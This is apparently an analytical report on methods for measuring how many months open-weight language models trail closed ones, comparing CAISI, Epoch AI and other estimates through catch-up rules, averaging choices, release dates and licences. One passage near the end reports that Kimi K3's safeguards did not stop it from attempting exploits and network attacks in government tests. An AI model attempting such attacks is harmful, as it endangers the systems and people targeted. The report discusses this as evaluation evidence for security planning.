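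CAISI nevertheless matched V4 Pro with GPT-5, from August 2025, and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, from that December. V4 Pro's lag would have been 4.4 months if it had been matched with GPT-5.2, and GLM-5.2's would have been 10.3 months if it had been matched with GPT-5.

GLM-5.2 is probably somewhat better than V4 Pro. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, which puts it above V4 Pro in the July ranking. But the July table doesn't show how large the gap is, because it gives no combined scores like those in May. With the four shared domains weighted equally, GLM-5.2's average over the eight tests is only 2.2 points higher, and 1.8 of those points come from the hacking challenges.

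Better hacking skills can explain part of the change from eight months to six, and the new set of tests probably explains part of it too. CAISI could separate the two effects by recalculating V4 Pro's lag on the July tests. Until it does, the two reports are poor evidence that the lag shrank between April and June.

Artificial Analysis also revised its index between June and late November, and Chinese models did slightly worse on some of the added tests, such as one that tracks how often a model makes things up. In June the index gave GLM-5.2 a score of 51. In late November the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware, though Chinese models almost certainly hadn't got worse. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65. The gap of 18 points is twice June's gap, but part of the increase may come from the revision.

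### New tests for each era

Cloutier and colleagues think it is a mistake to measure models from every period with the same tests. Tests from 2023 are saturated and would show almost no lag today, while today's tests are too hard to distinguish between models from 2023.

To solve this, they divided the history of language models into three eras and used different benchmarks for each. For the first era, up to 2024, they used four tests of school mathematics, short programming problems, trivia and general knowledge. The second era began in September 2024 with o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length. Its tests included harder mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam. For the current era, in which models work as agents, they used four tests of long tasks such as software engineering, web research and customer service in a bank.

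They ran most of the tests themselves and took the remaining scores from Artificial Analysis and the company Datacurve. They ran open models with the software, hardware and settings in use when each model came out. To combine the tests, they set the best result of the era to 100, scaled the other models' results to match, and averaged the benchmarks with equal weight.

The catch-up times are:

| Era | Closed model to catch | First open model to catch it | Time |
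|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1-0528, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |

The 17 months start at GPT-3.5 Turbo's release in March 2023. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era as in the one before.

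The halving depends heavily on which closed models are used to measure the lag. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 for the current era because experts generally treat it as the era's start. GPT-5.2 came out less than three weeks later and did better on that era's tests, and open models took six months to pass it. In the first era, DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o, the last leading closed model of that period, after about seven months. If GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 replace the first and third closed models, the lags are about 7, 8.5 and 6 months, and the halving disappears.

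Scaling by the best result also makes the same difference in raw scores larger when the test is harder for the best model. Suppose the best model scores 40% on a hard test and another scores 36%. After scaling, they score 100 and 90, a gap of 10. If the raw scores are 96% and 92%, the scaled gap is only about 4.

New tests solve the saturation problem and leave developers less time to tune their models, but they don't remove tuning altogether. Cloutier and colleagues write that Kimi K3, an open model, may score higher than Claude Fable 5, a closed one, on their combined measure, but that they still prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products and largely to the limits of benchmarks.

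### The dispute over private tests

Keeping the questions secret can help prevent tuning, but it also keeps outsiders from checking whether the test is any good. If PortBench's hidden checks rejected correct programs, nobody outside CAISI could find the error. CAISI said in May that it planned to publish a detailed description of PortBench. That would help, but outsiders would still have to trust the scores.

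Critics also can't rerun a private test with a different setup. Brand and Lambert object that CAISI and Epoch AI both use simple agent programs, while developers train their models to work in richer ones such as Claude Code and OpenCode. They note that readers might conclude from results in simple setups that models can't yet move an application to another programming language, although programmers have already moved Bun, a large software tool, in a change of a million lines. PortBench tests this kind of work, but because it is private, Brand and Lambert can't run V4 Pro in OpenCode to see whether its 44% score would rise.

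Brand thinks the gap in real performance between open and closed models is smaller than Lambert thinks it is. Brand also helped Cloutier and colleagues choose and check the benchmarks for their study, so the study and the criticism of CAISI aren't fully independent.

Another common objection is that CAISI, as a US government agency, has an interest in the result. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says the agency likely has its own political agenda, and contrasts the widening gap CAISI found with the roughly steady one on the Artificial Analysis index. This is a good reason to want outside checks, but it doesn't show which way any bias would go. CAISI, which NIST counts as key to advancing American leadership in AI, could also benefit from making a rival look dangerously close.

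Private tests may also favour closed models, because an evaluator can run an open model without showing the questions to anyone but must send them to a closed model over the internet. CAISI reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services. Only the closed models' developers could have had the chance to keep PortBench's tasks or train on them. There is no sign that anyone did, and the hidden checks needn't leave CAISI.

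CAISI's main defences are that it chose its tests in advance and that it reproduced developers' published scores. Choosing the tests in advance doesn't rule out a list that favoured American models from the start. In July CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's scores, on GPQA Diamond and on a 2026 mathematics contest, but both tests consist of standalone questions, so the matching scores are little evidence of whether CAISI's agent program suits GLM-5.2.

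Outside audits would answer more of the objections. ARC Prize has an independent academic panel that audits how it tests models on its hidden puzzles. Five AI labs sponsor its work on a later benchmark, which critics could cite as another possible conflict of interest. But the panel can at least examine the testing process without making the questions public. CAISI could let a similar panel inspect PortBench.

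### How to separate tuning from ability

The most direct test of whether preparation for public benchmarks hides part of the gap would be to write one large set of tasks, divide it at random, publish one half and keep the other secret. Suppose that, after a year, new closed models score 85% on the public half and 82% on the secret half, while new open models score 83% and 70%. Because the random split makes the halves about equally hard, closed models gained three points from preparation and open models gained 13. Preparation therefore shrank a real 12-point gap to two points on the public half. If open models scored 73% and 70% instead, the gap would be 12 points on both halves, so preparation would not have changed it.

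To express the effect in months, an evaluator would also have to run older closed models on both halves. The public half would then give the apparent lag of open models, and the secret half would give their actual lag on tasks of that kind.

Fresh questions are a cheaper alternative. A downloaded model's weights don't change, so a question written after the download can't have been in its training data. An evaluator could give V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 an old test and a new one of the same type. If V4 Pro's score fell more on the new test, that would suggest it had relied more on questions it had seen. School mathematics contests produce new problems every year, but they are now too easy, so the evaluator would need a harder test that is also renewed regularly. Fresh questions also wouldn't reveal training on similar tasks, because that training would raise scores on the new questions too.

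Epoch AI could use FrontierMath to test whether access to benchmark problems inflates OpenAI's scores, which would make the open models' lag look longer. OpenAI has access to most of the problems but not all of them, so Epoch AI could compare OpenAI's models with other closed models on both groups. If OpenAI's lead were larger on the problems it has access to, and the two groups were otherwise similar, access would be inflating its scores.

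None of these checks would show whether the agent program was lowering a model's score. To find out, CAISI would need to rerun V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 on PortBench, each in the program its developer recommends. If most of the 16-point gap disappeared, the agent program would be the most likely explanation for it. If the gap stayed, V4 Pro would probably be worse at the tasks.

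## When an open model counts as having caught up

Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag in early 2026 depends on when an open model counts as having caught up with a closed one. The same benchmark scores give a lag of four months under a lenient rule, which requires the open model to outscore a past leader in at least 5% of bootstrap resamples, and six months under a strict rule, which requires its ECI estimate to be higher than the past leader's. The score gap is 8 points in both cases because it is calculated without a catch-up rule.

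Two months is a large change, equal to half the published lag and half the difference between that lag and the eight months CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### One model under four rules

Kimi K2.6, the best open model in Epoch AI's May table, came out on 20 April 2026 with an ECI of 151.6. Epoch AI didn't publish a lag for it, so the lags below are simple subtractions using the scores and release dates in that table.

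| Catch-up rule | Closed model that starts the clock | Its release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count from the release of the last record-holder that K2.6 beats | GPT-5 Pro (150.2) | 7 October 2025 | 6.4 months |
| Count from the first closed model to score higher than K2.6 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) | 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| Count from a closed model with a similar score, record-holder or not | Gemini 3 Flash (150.9) | 17 December 2025 | 4.1 months |
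| Treat K2.6 as tied with every leader before February | Claude Opus 4.6 (155.3) and GPT-5.3-Codex (155.9) | 5 February 2026 | 2.4 months |

The last row is only an illustration, since Epoch AI doesn't list the leaders that K2.6 tied with.

The first two rows differ because no closed record-holder scored exactly 151.6; the closed record jumped from 150.2 to 153.5 on 18 November. Closed developers presumably passed 151.6 in private during the six weeks before that, but outsiders can't tell when. A straight line between the two records reaches 151.6 on 25 October, which makes the lag 5.8 months. A range of 5.0 to 6.4 months would describe the evidence better than any of the three figures. Barry does give a range of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's hacking index.

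The third row is the easiest to get wrong. Gemini 3 Flash came out a month after Gemini 3 Pro and never held the record, so matching K2.6 with it shows how old a comparable product is, not how far K2.6 is behind the frontier. The result also depends heavily on which model is chosen. Claude Sonnet 4.6, another closed model that never held the record, scored one point more than K2.6, and matching those two would give a lag of only two months.

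*How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the rule in the second row. A short post, *how far do open weights trail the frontier*, applies the same rule to ECI scores because its author finds the Artificial Analysis index too crude. A reader replied that Epoch AI's own result seemed to agree closely with Artificial Analysis, but that is true only of Epoch AI's published figure of four months. Epoch AI's six-month figure is the one comparable to the post's strict lags.

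Even when evaluators agree on which closed model an open model has matched, they can measure the lag from different dates. UK AISI counts from the day the closed model came out, while Epoch AI counts from the day it lost the lead. If K2.6 had tied exactly with GPT-5.2 Pro, which led from 11 December to 5 February, its lag would have been 4.3 months by UK AISI's count and 2.4 months by Epoch AI's.

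Epoch AI's count makes more sense for measuring distance to the frontier. A model that ties with GPT-5.2 Pro is as good as the best closed model was on 4 February, so it is about two and a half months behind. UK AISI's count is better for a buyer who wants to know the age of the closed model that the open one could replace. The difference could matter for GLM-5.2, which matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on UK AISI's short hacking tasks. If no closed model did clearly better than those two until Mythos Preview appeared in April, Epoch AI's count would put GLM-5.2 about two months behind instead of four.

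### Why poorly measured models look closer

Under the 5% rule, an open model counts as having caught up with a leader unless the data show that the leader is better. The less precise the data, the more leaders it counts as having caught up with.

The chance that K2.6 outscores a given leader in a resample depends on the difference between their scores and the standard error of that difference, which is the typical size of its error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance falls to 5% when the leader is ahead by 1.64 standard errors. K2.6 would therefore tie with leaders up to 1.6 points ahead if the standard error were 1 point, or up to 6.6 points ahead if it were 4 points.

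The table applies this to the closed models that held the record before K2.6 came out. The scores come from Epoch AI. The standard errors are made up, and for simplicity each column uses the same one for every leader.

| Leader and the date it took the lead | ECI | Chance that K2.6 outscores it, standard error 1 | Standard error 2 | Standard error 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, 7 October | 150.2 | 92% | 76% | 64% |
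| Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November | 153.5 | 3% | 18% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December | 154.2 | 0.5% | 10% | 26% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February | 155.9 | Under 0.1% | 2% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February | 156.6 | Under 0.1% | 0.6% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March | 157.7 | Under 0.1% | 0.1% | 6% |
| **Lag under the 5% rule** | | **5.0 months** | **2.4 months** | **None** |

K2.6 has the same score in all three columns. In the last one it counts as having caught up completely, because the data are too poor to rule out that it equals GPT-5.4 Pro, which was still leading on 20 April.

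Epoch AI doesn't publish the standard errors of these differences, but a value near 2 points looks plausible, since paired resamples cancel the shared error. With that value, the day-by-day method gives an average lag of 3.5 months for the period from 27 January, when Kimi K2.5 came out, to 28 May. With no allowance for error, it gives 6.6 months. Epoch AI's figures, for a period that starts 26 days earlier, are four months with the allowance and six without.

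Under this rule, an open model's measured lag can grow just because evaluators know its score more precisely. Suppose K2.6 starts with few benchmark results and a standard error of 2 points. If evaluators run more tests and its score stays at 151.6 while the standard error falls to 1, its lag rises from 2.4 months to 5.0. New open models are the most likely to have few results, so the rule understates their lag when people are most interested in it.

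Errors in the closed model's score have the same effect. GPT-5.2 Pro's interval is 12.6 points wide, compared with 10.2 for the ordinary GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on the same day. But a wide interval helps an open model only if it extends well above the model's score. The interval for GLM-4.6, an open model from September 2025, is 14 points wide, but most of it is below the model's score of 141.4, so GLM-4.6 would gain little.

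The lenient rule does solve one problem, which is that the strict rule is too sensitive to differences in score that nobody can measure, such as a tenth of an ECI point. Under the strict rule, an open model that scored 154.1 on 20 April would have been 4.3 months behind, while one that scored 154.2 would have been 2.4 months behind, because it would have just beaten GPT-5.2 Pro.

Still, the 5% rule applies the uncertainty in only one direction. An equally cautious person could require K2.6 to beat a past leader in 95% of resamples before counting it as having caught up. With a standard error of 2 points, K2.6 would then fail even against GPT-5, and its lag would be 8.4 months. The same score and error can give a lag of 2.4, 5.0 or 8.4 months, depending on how much evidence of catching up the rule requires. It is natural to report this as a best estimate of five months with a range around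 it. Epoch AI's May estimate gives a 90% interval for the score gap but none for the lag.

Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate included an interval for the lag, but it too counted statistical ties as matches, so the whole interval probably understates how long open models took to draw level. DeepSeek-V2 scored slightly lower than GPT-4, and Llama 3.1 405B, which outscored GPT-4, came out about two months later. Counting DeepSeek-V2 as a match therefore shortened the lag at GPT-4's level by up to two months.

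A fixed allowance, chosen in advance, would avoid both problems. If evaluators agreed that a difference of 2 ECI points is too small to matter, K2.6 would count as level with Gemini 3 Pro but not with GPT-5.2 Pro, and its lag would be 4.3 months however many tests it had taken. The 2-point allowance would be arbitrary, but everyone could see it, and it wouldn't favor models with missing data.

### Averaging over levels, days or releases

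A single lag figure also depends on the date it is measured. Suppose an open model released on 1 June matches a level that closed models passed on 1 February, which puts it four months behind. If no better open model arrives for three months, the lag grows to seven months by 31 August. A second open model, released on 1 September and also four months behind, then brings the lag back down.

The lag is four months when averaged over releases, and five and a half when averaged over the days from June to August. Averaging over score levels also gives five and a half months if the closed frontier rises steadily, because the second model is the first open one to reach every level between the first model's score and its own. Closed models had passed the lowest of those levels seven months before its release and the highest four months before.

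UK AISI measures the lag at an open model's release. GLM-5.2 was 4.3 months behind on short hacking tasks when it came out on 16 June, and a month later, when Kimi K3 appeared, it was 5.3 months behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag on a particular day, 3 December 2026, and puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was already out in late November, so its lag at release must have been shorter than 93 days. If no better open model comes out before then, the same count will reach 124 days on 3 January.

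In October 2025 Epoch AI averaged the lag over ECI levels, and in May 2026 it averaged over days. The choice affects how much each open model counts. Between 27 January and 28 May, Kimi K2.5 was the best open model for 83 days and K2.6 for 39, so a daily average gives K2.5 more than twice the weight of K2.6. But K2.5 raised the open record by less than two points and K2.6 by 3.4, so an average over levels would give K2.6 about twice the weight of K2.5.

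The lenient rule shortens Epoch AI's May figure and the daily average lengthens it, so the two choices partly cancel. CAISI's figure of eight months for V4 Pro uses neither. The closest ECI equivalent is the five-month lag for K2.6, which came out four days before V4 Pro, because that lag is measured on release day with no allowance for ties. Comparing these two figures reduces the disagreement between CAISI and Epoch AI's index from four months to three. K2.6 and V4 Pro are different models, so the comparison is rough, but the catch-up rule and the averaging together seem to explain a minor part of the disagreement.

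Which average to use depends on the purpose. A security team needs the lag at release, because attackers can use a model from the day its weights are public. A researcher describing how far behind open models usually are should average over days, since most days aren't release days.

Fitting trend lines avoids the need for a match. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, fitted them to METR's time horizons and estimated that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy.

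Fitting lines to the scores keeps a single lucky score from deciding the lag, but the lag still depends on the task length at which Mozilla measures it. Mozilla calculates that the length of task models can complete doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones, so the lag shrinks by 1.6 months with each doubling. If the lag is 4.4 months for ten-hour tasks, it is 6.0 months for five-hour tasks and 2.8 months for 20-hour tasks. Extending the lines would put open models ahead after fewer than three doublings beyond ten hours, which is a good reason not to extend them.

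### Lucky scores and missing tests

Under threshold timing, the method of the 17-benchmark study, an open model counts as having caught up only if it fully reaches the threshold score, so 49.9% doesn't count as 50%. On ARC-AGI-2, the authors set the thresholds closer together than the usual five percentage points because several models scored within a small range.

Scores vary from run to run, so the first model to cross a threshold tends to be one that scored above its true ability. This makes the crossing dates for both open and closed models too early. The lag would still be right if both dates were too early by the same amount, but evaluators usually test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances at a lucky score. The authors acknowledge this bias but don't correct for it.

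A made-up example shows how much luck can change the measured lag. Suppose several open and closed models would each average 48% on a test over many runs, with a standard deviation of 3 points between runs. Each model then has a 25% chance of reaching 50% by luck in a single run. If evaluators run six of these closed models and two of the open ones once each, the chance that at least one reaches 50% is 83% for the closed models and 44% for the open ones. Suppose also that, on each side, a model that is really good enough to reach 50% comes out three months later. Luck then moves the closed crossing forward by an average of 2.5 months and the open crossing by 1.3, which adds over a month to the measured lag.

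Untested open models lengthen the measured lag even when luck plays no part, and test results can be sparse. A reader of the study pointed out that the last Chinese model he knew METR to have tested was a version of Kimi K2 from November 2025. The study rejects thresholds where an important model is missing, which should remove the worst cases. This doesn't correct for luck, because a model that crossed a threshold by luck is still in the data.

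The same reader questioned the study's ten-month data point for Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. The earliest closed model he listed as beating it on ARC-AGI-2 was Grok 4, from July 2025, which suggests a lag of six to seven months. The authors replied that they count each gap on the day an open model closes it, and that K2.5 had closed a gap that was about ten months old.

Two different estimates of the lag can both be right if they measure different things. On a hypothetical test, closed models passed 10% in March 2025 and 15% in July, and no open model passed either mark until K2.5 passed both in January 2026. The lag at 15% is six months, which fairly describes K2.5. The lag at 10% is ten months, which describes the earlier open models, none of which had reached 10%. An average over thresholds mixes the two lags, so it is in effect an average over score levels, like Epoch AI's October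 2025 average.

The authors had a good reason to date each gap by the open model's release. Dating it by the closed model's release would show how long open models took to match the closed models of a given month, but that can't work yet for recent months. By May, a threshold that closed models first passed in February would have a recorded lag only if an open model had passed it within three months. The slower cases would be missing, so open models would always seem to have sped up recently.

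The authors suggest that an index like the ECI could help to estimate how much luck contributes. The fitted equation gives an expected score for any model on any benchmark in the index, so a researcher could date each crossing by expected scores instead of actual ones. This would reduce both problems, because expected scores depend much less on one lucky run and exist even for models that nobody ran on that benchmark. But expected scores based on one capability number per model would also smooth away much of any real difference between private and public tests, and that difference is the study's main finding.

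## Which release dates and which models are counted

Evaluators who use the same index and catch-up rule can still get different lags for a model if they count different release dates or different models. Kimi K3, an open model that Moonshot launched in July 2026, has an ECI score of 157.3 in a table that Epoch AI compiled on 1 September. Its lag behind the first closed model with a higher score can be from 2.8 to 4.7 months, depending on which dates and models are counted.

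| Closed models counted | First to outscore Kimi K3 | Lag at service launch, 16 July | Lag at release of weights, 27 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the table | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March | 4.4 months | 4.7 months |
| All except OpenAI's Pro versions | GPT-5.5, 23 April | 2.8 months | 3.1 months |

Epoch AI's published figure for Kimi K3 is 4.4 months, which fits the first row and the launch date. The Pro models are more expensive versions of OpenAI's ordinary models. They belong on the list if the aim is to measure what closed developers can do, but a buyer who would never pay for them could reasonably leave them out.

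Epoch AI scores OpenAI's Pro versions, but its May table has no ECI for Grok 4 Heavy or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, the comparable products that xAI and Google released in summer 2025. Either might have reached GPT-5's level up to four weeks before GPT-5 came out.

### When the clock starts

Epoch AI's May table gives OpenAI's o3 two dates. The publication date is 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced the model, and the version release date is 16 April 2025, when customers could use it. The first open model to score higher was Kimi K2.5, on 27 January 2026. Open models took 9.4 months to pass o3, counted from its release, or 13.2 months, counted from its announcement.

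An announcement is better evidence than a release of when a developer first had a capability. But the benchmark scores in the table belong to the April version, and OpenAI had almost four months after the December announcement to improve the model. Measuring the lag from December would credit OpenAI with a score it may not have reached until later. Epoch AI uses the April date for its frontier.

Updates to open models cause the same problem in reverse. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 when it came out in December 2024, and an updated version scored 137.2 the following March. An older Epoch AI table lists the March version with the December publication date. Sorting that table by publication date would place DeepSeek's March score three months too early, which would shorten the measured lag.

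### Closed models that few people can use

Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of the large increase in its capabilities, and instead shared it with a limited set of partners for defensive security work. jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki and not a strong source, dates the model's system card to 7 April 2026. OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5 Pro about two weeks later, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June.

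Epoch AI's September table has no score for Mythos Preview or for a later restricted model, Mythos 5. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* says outsiders could not independently evaluate Mythos 5 because Anthropic never released it publicly, which may be one reason for the missing scores. However, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a separate index to judge Mythos Preview, and called the model a major advance in developing exploits. A lag measured on that index could therefore start from a model that the public could never buy.

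CAISI had test results for Mythos Preview by July, when it assessed GLM-5.2. It is less clear whether the later assessment of Kimi K3 includes Mythos Preview in its American trend line, because UK AISI and CAISI say only that the line shows results from frontier US models.

Including Mythos Preview wouldn't change Kimi K3's overall lag, since GPT-5.4 Pro had already passed K3's score in March, but it could change the lag of the next open models. An open model that scored 162 would be just below Fable 5, so its lag would be counted from 9 June. If Mythos Preview also scores above 162, the lag would start two months earlier. Nobody can check this on the public index, because the ECI scores Anthropic calculated for Mythos Preview rely partly on Anthropic's internal benchmarks.

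The choice of models and release dates already affects the measured lag on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into attacks. In Anthropic's results, GLM-5.3 performs about as well as Mythos Preview, which makes the lag about four months. In Z.ai's own results, GLM-5.3 is behind Fable 5. If only generally released models count, the lag could be measured from as late as Fable 5's release in June and could be as short as about two months.

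The earlier date suits UK AISI's question, which is how long defenders with access to the best closed systems have to prepare. Anthropic's partners had that access from April. Everyone else had to wait, so they had less than four months to prepare.

Even when a model is on general sale, its score may include another model's answers. When Fable 5 declines a request, an evaluator can let the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead. Artificial Analysis found that this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. It included those answers in Fable 5's score, which therefore describes what a customer gets rather than the performance of Fable 5 alone.

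Developers also have models they never release or haven't released yet. Epoch AI's May table includes a few, such as Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, which has no ECI score. In principle, an evaluator could measure the lag between the dates when developers finished their models. If closed developers waited three months before release and open developers waited one, a published lag of four months would become six. Outsiders rarely know either wait, so about the best they can do is count from the date when someone outside the company could first use a model.

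### When an open model becomes open

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) already called it open-source on 18 July. The model's download page, Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026), still showed a countdown with less than two days left. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, as Lv's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026) and Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) reported.

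Between 16 and 27 July, Kimi K3 was a closed model that Moonshot had promised to open. Nobody else could run it, and Moonshot could have changed its mind. Under this report's definition, GLM-5.2 was still the best open model until 27 July, but Epoch AI's table lists Kimi K3 under 16 July.

The error has little effect on an average. The first closed model to beat GLM-5.2's score of 152.0 in the September table was Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. On 16 July, the open lag was therefore 7.9 months if GLM-5.2 still counted as the best open model, and 4.4 months if Kimi K3 did. An error of three and a half months that lasts eleven days changes a yearly average by about a tenth of a month. If a developer held its weights back for three months, the same mistake would change the average by almost a month.

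For security, the date the weights are released matters because anyone can then remove the safeguards, but the date the service opens can matter too. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights were out and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on the simulated network. An attacker could also have used the service, although Moonshot could still have monitored the account and closed it.

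Kimi K3 is a 1.56-terabyte download, according to Willison, so most people will use it through a hosting company. For them, the useful date is when a company they trust starts to offer it, rather than when the weights are published.

### Looking back and looking ahead

DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview on several benchmarks in January 2025, 4.3 months after o1-preview's release in September 2024. A chart of the lag over time could show those 4.3 months at January, as the age of the closed model that the best open model had just matched, or at September, as the time open models would take to match the new closed model.

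People who plan for the future usually want the forward-looking lag, which is how long open models will take to match today's leading closed model. Nobody can measure it until open models catch up, and leaving out closed models that haven't been matched yet makes the lag look too short. Suppose open models take four months to match half of all closed models and ten months to match the other half. Someone who looks at closed models released six months ago will find only the four-month cases and conclude that the average lag is four months, when it is actually seven.

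The table illustrates this with Epoch AI's September scores. It lists each closed model that has set a record since November 2025 and how long an open model took to score higher. For Kimi K3, it uses the date the weights were released.

| Closed record-holder | Released | ECI | First open model to beat it | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | Kimi K3 | 8.2 months |
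| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | Kimi K3 | 7.5 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | Kimi K3 | 5.7 months |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | None by 1 September | More than 5.9 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | None by 1 September | More than 4.3 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | None by 1 September | More than 2.8 months |

Kimi K3 ended all three finished waits on the same day, so the closed models released later necessarily had shorter waits. The decline from 8.2 months to 5.7 therefore doesn't show that open models are speeding up. The wait for GPT-5.4 Pro, the next model listed, was unfinished but already longer than the wait for GPT-5.3 Codex.

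Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They usually use the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each unfinished case for as long as it was observed. Four of the six closed models had been observed for at least 5.7 months. An open model beat one of them at that point, so the estimated share still unbeaten falls to three quarters. Two had been observed for 7.5 months, and an open model beat one of those, which halves the share to three eighths. This is the first time the share falls below half, so the median wait is 7.5 months. Treating the unfinished waits as ending on 1 September would give a median of 5.8 months.

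If the wait for Fable 5 matched the median, an open model would pass it in late January 2027. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only six cases, three of which ended with the same release, and it assumes that the newest closed models are no harder to match than older ones. GLM-5.3, released in August, also has no score in the table, so one of the waits counted as unfinished may already have ended.

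A simpler remedy is to count only closed models old enough that open models have matched nearly all of them, such as those released more than a year ago. This avoids most of the bias, but the result shows how quickly open models caught up last year. The backward-looking lag avoids the problem altogether, which is why the 17-benchmark study uses it, but it can't be used to answer the question about today's leader.

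### Which open model the lag describes

CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month average lag describe different open models. Epoch AI follows whichever open model has the highest score, and in May it had no score for V4 Pro. Its September table scores V4 Pro at 149.2, below the 151.0 for Kimi K2.6, which came out four days before V4 Pro.

K2.6 was 5.0 months behind at release and V4 Pro was 8.5 months behind, counting from the release of the first closed model with a higher score. For V4 Pro, that model was GPT-5, which CAISI had also matched it with. On this evidence, Epoch AI's index and CAISI's tests roughly agree about V4 Pro, and much of the apparent dispute comes from comparing V4 Pro with the average for the best open models.

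The agreement may be partly luck. V4 Pro's 90% interval runs from 147.5 to 151.2, and if its score were 1.1 points higher, it would pass both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, cutting the lag to 5.2 months. Still, an evaluator who tests one open model measures that model's lag, which equals the lag of open models in general only if no better open model was available.

A missing label can have a similar effect. In the May table, the column for whether a model is open is blank for GLM-5.1, an open model that Z.ai released on 7 April. A calculation that selects open models by that column would skip GLM-5.1 and keep K2.5 as the leading open model until K2.6 was released on 20 April. With the May scores, the omission hardly matters, because GLM-5.1 scores just below GPT-5. With the September scores, GLM-5.1 scores above GPT-5 Pro, and counting it would cut the lag on 7 April from 8.0 months to 4.6.

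### Chinese models and open models

Epoch AI has also used the ECI to compare countries, and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Its October 2025 estimate of the gap between open and closed models, which covers most of the same period, was about half as long. Epoch AI nevertheless describes the two gaps as very similar, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed.

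The lists of models are very similar. For the country comparison, Epoch AI treats scores within one ECI point as equal. Under that rule, the May scores give the same lag for open and Chinese models on every day from mid-2023 to the end of 2025, except between 23 July and 19 September 2024. In those eight weeks, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was about level with the best closed model, while the best Chinese model, Qwen2-72B, was about six months behind. This difference adds less than half a month to the average Chinese lag over the whole period.

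Most of the difference between the estimates of three and a half months and seven months must therefore come from the method. The country comparison averages over days, so it includes a long stretch of 2023 and 2024 with very high lags, because Chinese models took 14 months to match GPT-4. The October estimate averages over levels of capability, so GPT-4's level counts no more than any other, and it treats statistical ties as matches.

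The lag also depends on whether it is counted from a model's release or its announcement. The best Chinese models at the end of 2025 scored about 145.3 in the country comparison table, still below o3's 146.8. The lag on 31 December was therefore 8.5 months counted from o3's release, but it would have been 12.4 months counted from its announcement.

In the 17-benchmark study, the Chinese-only lag is notably longer than the open lag before July 2024 and nearly the same from then on. On the ECI, the two lists agree. The study probably differs because it also measures when models pass easier thresholds, which American and French open models could pass well before any open model reached GPT-4's level.

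### Licences and closed flagships

The country and open-model lists have begun to differ again, because some companies that publish weights now keep their best models closed. Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max on 19 May 2026 and offers it only as a service. It scored 153.6 in the September table, and until Kimi K3 came out it was ahead of every open model and every other Chinese one. Counting it makes the Chinese lag about three weeks shorter than the open lag for the two months between the two releases.

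Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was the best open model of mid-2024, but Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 without the weights, so it counts as closed. If more companies did this, the open lag could grow even while those companies caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic, because the lag depends on what developers choose to release openly as well as on what they can build.

Evaluators must also decide whether a model with a restrictive licence counts as open. Epoch AI's table lists Kimi K2, from July 2025, under restricted use. According to Willison, its licence requires commercial products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. This condition wouldn't affect most users. But a non-commercial licence, such as the one the table lists for MiniMax-M2.7, bars businesses from building products on the model.

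Counting only models with unrestricted licences would lengthen the older lags. Llama 3.1 405B, which has a restricted licence, passed GPT-4 after 16.3 months. The first model with an unrestricted licence to do so was Qwen2.5-72B, after 18.2 months. The stricter rule makes no difference from January 2025 onwards, because every model labelled open in the May table that has set a new record for open models since then has an unrestricted licence. Licences hardly matter for estimates of what attackers can do, since someone planning a crime is unlikely to be deterred by licence terms.

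## Whether a month is a stable unit, and whether the lag is growing

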